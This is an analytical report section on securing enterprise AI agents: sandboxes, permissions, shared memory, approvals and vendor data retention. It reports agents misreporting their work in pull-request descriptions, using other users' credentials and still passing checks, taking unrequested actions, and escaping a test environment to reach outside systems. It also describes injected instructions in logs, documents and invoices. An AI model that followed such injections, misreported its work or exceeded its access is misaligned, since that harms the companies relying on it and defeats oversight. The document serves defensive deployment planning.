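Research on coding agents has more measurements, but they are hard to combine. Rashidi's July 2026 review covers 39 papers and finds that researchers study isolation, access control and stale checks separately. None of the five papers on isolation or the six on access control compares its system with the other approach on a shared benchmark. A company therefore can't tell from these papers whether stricter permissions would stop more attacks than a stronger sandbox, or how much it would gain from using both. Rashidi did not replicate the results and acknowledges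 that his search was not exhaustive, so he may have missed a comparison.

Some studies measure an agent with and without a control. The Open Agent Passport has the most striking result, but it holds only while the checking system is uncompromised. Mohammadi and colleagues' email test comes closer to measuring harmful writes, but it covered only one kind of write, under faults the developers had chosen.

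Harm without an attacker is even less well covered. Rashidi describes a 500-scenario benchmark that used about 7,500 runs to measure how often coding agents take actions nobody requested. Removing a sentence that stated what the agent was authorised to do raised Claude Code's rate from zero to 17.1%. None of the access-control papers in the review tests whether its controls would stop such actions. The benchmark result suggests that a company should test its agent with the hurried requests engineers write during an incident, which may not state any limits.

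Podala Narasimha proposes a benchmark that would help fill these gaps. It would place malicious instructions in a cluster's logs, tickets and tool descriptions, then count completed tasks and successful attacks with no controls, with each layer alone and with all layers together. He also proposes testing whether the controls can be bypassed, measuring the delay each one adds, and recording the number of approvals and the waiting times per incident. A company that already runs a tool gateway could collect the approval figures from its own logs.

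## Deciding which enterprise workflows isolation does not make safe

An agent can cause harm even when every control works as designed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe an agent that installs security patches and can write to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow both. Even without an attacker, an agent whose goal is to maximise uptime might turn off security updates because they cause reboots.

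### Permitted actions and misleading reports

Narrower permissions would have protected the firewall logs, but they can't block pointless restarts of prod-api without also blocking useful ones. Podala Narasimha leaves it to the people who approve calls and review pull requests to judge whether an action is useful.

Those people often rely on the agent's own account of its work. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* and found that the description was badly at odds with the code in 1.7% of them. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming a change that the agent had not made. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally match their changes.

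Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with misleading descriptions, compared with 80.0% of those with more accurate ones. At these rates, about 17 in 1,000 pull requests would have a misleading description, and reviewers would accept about five of those, perhaps after corrections. The figures come from ordinary coding work, so they are weak evidence about a hijacked agent, which could write a false description that looks right.

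*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites studies of code repositories in which many pull requests from agents received no human review. A company that relies on pull requests to control production changes should block merging until a person has read both the code and the description.

### What the model provider receives

The network allowlist has to let an agent send its context to the model provider, so the provider's terms govern any customer records in that context. Those terms can change when a company switches to a newer model.

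In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its newest class of models and began keeping their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud. Customers objected, and Anthropic dropped the requirement when it released Claude Fable 5.1. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the replacement system stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026 and to offer eligible customers zero retention until then. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* notes that OpenAI and other rivals had continued to offer zero retention.

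A company that upgraded its repair agent in June could have started letting the provider keep customer data for a month, even though its sandbox and network rules stayed the same. Reviewers should check the terms for the exact model before each upgrade. Even with zero retention, the provider still has to process the text, so if data may not leave the company at all, the company has to run the model itself or keep the agent away from that data.

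### One agent, many users

Teams often share an operations agent. The users have different rights, but the agent has one memory and one set of connectors and settings, which all users still share even if each gets a fresh sandbox. A junior user could teach the agent a behavior that it later repeats in an administrator's session, with the administrator's rights.

Microsoft addresses this by building the environment around the caller before the model starts to reason. The caller's role determines:

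- which tools the agent has
- which resources the sandbox can reach
- which memory the agent can read or change
- which credentials the proxy may supply
- which actions need approval

Under Microsoft's rule, the environment may narrow the caller's authority, but the agent may never widen it, even indirectly. A developer with rights only in staging must not be able to use the agent to restart prod-api, whether through another tool, a shared connector, an instruction in memory or the agent's own more privileged identity.

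Microsoft's engineers describe a design with four roles (readers, users, operators and administrators), but the product's documentation lists no operator role. Standard users cannot approve actions or change connectors, but they can upload documents to the shared knowledge base. If the agent follows an instruction in one of those documents during an administrator's session, the standard user has influenced a session with more authority than their own. A customer can test for this by having a standard user upload a harmless false instruction and checking whether the agent follows it in an administrator's session.

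Shared memory can cause errors even when every user is honest. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores this definition and applies it to another user who means the calendar year, so that user gets a wrong count with no warning. An agent with write access could make the same mistake when archiving inactive customer accounts.

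In the tests, such carry-over changed 57% to 71% of later results. These rates don't measure how often the problem occurs at work, because the tests used the older model GPT-4o, with stored conventions and later tasks chosen because they were likely to conflict. Having a model remove user-specific conventions before the agent stored each interaction cut the rate from 57% to 6% for a shared Slack conversation, but only from 71% to 33% for a medical database where the agent's memory included reusable code.

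*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) tested an agent memory that held login details for 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the agent's search returned another user's credential. Agents seldom used it. One model used it in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in 3 of 60 with another. But when the memory lacked the current user's credential and presented someone else's as that user's own, each of seven models used that credential in 28 to 33 of 35 runs.

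Checking whether an agent completed its task would not reliably catch it using another person's account. In 29 runs, an agent did this and still passed the official check. In one of those runs, it bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card.

Naming each credential's owner in the memory cut misuse from 92 of 305 paired runs to 1. But each model successfully completed three to five fewer tasks when the memory was accurate, and much of the misuse returned when the memory named the wrong owner. Only giving each user a separate memory prevented the exposure entirely.

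A credential proxy can keep logins out of an agent's memory, but not the definitions and habits it learns. Podala Narasimha would divide memory by agent and by tenant (a customer or team), record where each entry came from, and keep earlier versions so that operators can undo a bad entry. For an agent that writes to production, this seems worth losing some shared experience. An administrator should review anything that less privileged users teach the agent before those entries reach a session that can change production.

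### Workflows that cross several systems

The controls on one step of a workflow may not cover the next. On Sema4.ai's agent platform, the virtual machine isolates only code execution. *Safe execution and isolation* explains that the platform sends Gmail messages, saves entries in the project tracker Linear and reads databases, all from outside that machine.

The review mode in Azure SRE Agent has a similar gap. It shows approve and deny buttons only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent would wait for permission to restart prod-api, but it could email customers about the outage or post in Teams without approval. Companies using the agent have to add separate policies for those actions.

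Azure SRE Agent can also investigate across clouds. In one case Microsoft describes, it checks an application's logs in Azure, then a database table and performance metrics in Amazon's cloud. Each cloud enforces its own permissions and keeps its own audit log. Neither can enforce a rule about the whole workflow, such as a ban on copying customer data from one cloud into a ticket in the other, so the company using the agent needs a gateway that handles both.

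Software hosted by a vendor gives the company fewer places to put controls. The Five Eyes agencies give two examples of overly broad permissions: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. If a vendor offers only permissions like these, the company can still filter the agent's calls at a gateway, but the vendor's servers will accept anything the agent's access token allows from anyone who obtains it. The company also can't add its own checks inside the vendor's system, and it can rehearse or undo a change only if the vendor provides a way to do so.

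In the gym booking case, the agent could remove a stranger from the waiting list but not put them back, which shows how much depends on the vendor. In its notice about the case, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised online service developers to scan their software for vulnerabilities and authenticate users properly. A business customer cannot do either for its vendor. If the vendor won't narrow the permission but offers read access separately, the safer choice is to give the agent read-only access and have employees make the changes.

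In a chain of agents, it also matters how far each agent trusts the others. Anthropic points out that separating a reader from a planner can backfire. If the main agent trusts a sub-agent's output more than a raw tool result, an injected instruction becomes more persuasive by passing through the sub-agent.

Errors can spread along a chain in the same way. In one of the Five Eyes agencies' hypothetical cases, agents invent results after a partial failure, and other agents accept them as true. In another, several agents jointly approve a mistaken payment, and investigators cannot tell which agent caused the mistake. The last check before a payment should therefore compare it with the original invoice, not the previous agent's summary.

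### Delay, computing and staff time

Even if a company can make a workflow safe, automating it with an agent may not be worthwhile. The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to consider other options for repetitive tasks, including dropping low-value processes.

Customers of Azure SRE Agent pay a fixed always-on charge plus a charge for the work the agent does. Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) describes a 30-day trial that waives the fixed charge for new customers. Since April 2026, Microsoft has based the charge for work on token use, so an agent stuck in a loop also increases the customer's bill.

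Approvals take up senior employees' time. In Azure SRE Agent, they require the administrator role, which Microsoft suggests giving to managers, cloud administrators and incident commanders. In the study of approval screens, volunteers using the best design took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that rate, 100 approvals a week would take less than an hour. Reaching an administrator at 3:47 a.m. may take much longer, and the service stays degraded in the meantime.

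Pull requests slow changes down. Gong and colleagues found that badly described ones took 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. *Plausible Is Not Enough* also cites evidence that AI-generated code goes through more rounds of review than code written by people.

The savings may still be large. Microsoft reports that it runs more than 1,300 of these agents across its own services, and that they have mitigated more than 35,000 incidents and save over 20,000 engineering hours a month. Microsoft sells the product, so a buyer should ask whether the estimate of hours saved accounts for the time its staff spend approving actions and maintaining the controls.

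### The dispute over granting access

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They argue that agents can behave in ways their developers did not expect and act faster than people can monitor them. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, they recommend putting resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The Canadian edition of this guidance, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), was still current in September.

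The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) used softer wording in July, advising organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges. It was responding to a test in which OpenAI's models escaped their testing environment, partly by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and then accessed systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such activity.

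Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and says this has made its developers more productive. It argues that as agents become able to do work that once needed a whole team, companies lose more by not using them, and should respond by capping the damage an agent can do. But in April 2026, it judged the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview too high for a general release.

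Microsoft also argues that with limits an agent cannot change, a company could let the agent work unattended on many tasks that would otherwise need approval. Microsoft has not yet made this change for Azure SRE Agent's writes to production systems.

Both companies sell agents and benefit when customers give those agents more access. The agencies probably favor less access, because they are responsible for preventing breaches and do not bear the consequences of slow repairs.

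Much of the disagreement depends on whether an organisation should judge a task's risk before or after applying controls. Restarting a production service may be risky for an agent with broad cloud access but fairly safe for one that can restart only that service, once an hour. The agencies don't say whether they mean risk before or after controls. They also recommend requiring human approval for high-stakes actions and increasing access gradually, which suggests that they expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks.

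The companies' argument is convincing for changes that an organisation can limit and reverse, but weaker for payments, contracts and other people's data. Anthropic's example concerns its own service, which its engineers can presumably restore. Neither company's article reports how often such access has caused an outage. The agencies' advice is therefore the better starting point, especially for an organisation with fewer security engineers than Microsoft or Anthropic.

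### Three decisions

The following table applies published criteria to three workflows. In the third, an agent compares suppliers' invoices with contracts and payment records.

| Criterion | Restart a staging service | Restart prod-api | Check supplier invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes agencies' advice | Low impact and easy to reverse | A person approves system resets | Sensitive data; payments are high-stakes |
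| Podala Narasimha's matrix | Act, then notify | Approval | Outside its scope |
| Microsoft's recommended mode | Autonomous | Review | No matching scenario |
| Meta's Rule of Two | Two properties, if staging holds no sensitive data | All three | Two, if the agent can't write or send anything |
| Decision | Unattended | Approval for each write | Read-only |

An agent can restart a staging service unattended if its credential doesn't work in production and the staging data contains no customer records. The company should also limit the number of restarts and notify the team of each one. Microsoft recommends starting in review mode and observing the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to autonomous mode for the kinds of action that people consistently approve.

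**Restarting prod-api** needs approval each time. The restart is recoverable, but it interrupts service to customers, and outsiders can influence the logs the agent uses to propose it. The operator should set review mode explicitly, because Microsoft's documentation lists autonomous as the default for incident response plans. An organisation that reads the Five Eyes advice strictly might have a person perform this restart if the service handles payments.

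**Checking supplier invoices** should stay read-only. The agent reads text that suppliers control and has access to confidential contracts, so under Meta's rule it should not also change records or send messages unsupervised. Requiring approval for each payment would satisfy that rule, but a mistaken payment can be hard to recover, and the agent can do most of the useful work by listing invoices that don't match their contracts and leaving the payments to an employee.

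An agent with read-only access still sends contract terms to the model provider, so an organisation that takes the agencies' advice on sensitive data literally would not use an agent for this workflow. An organisation that does use one should have the employee open the original invoice before paying, because a supplier could hide instructions in an invoice that make the agent leave that invoice off the list.
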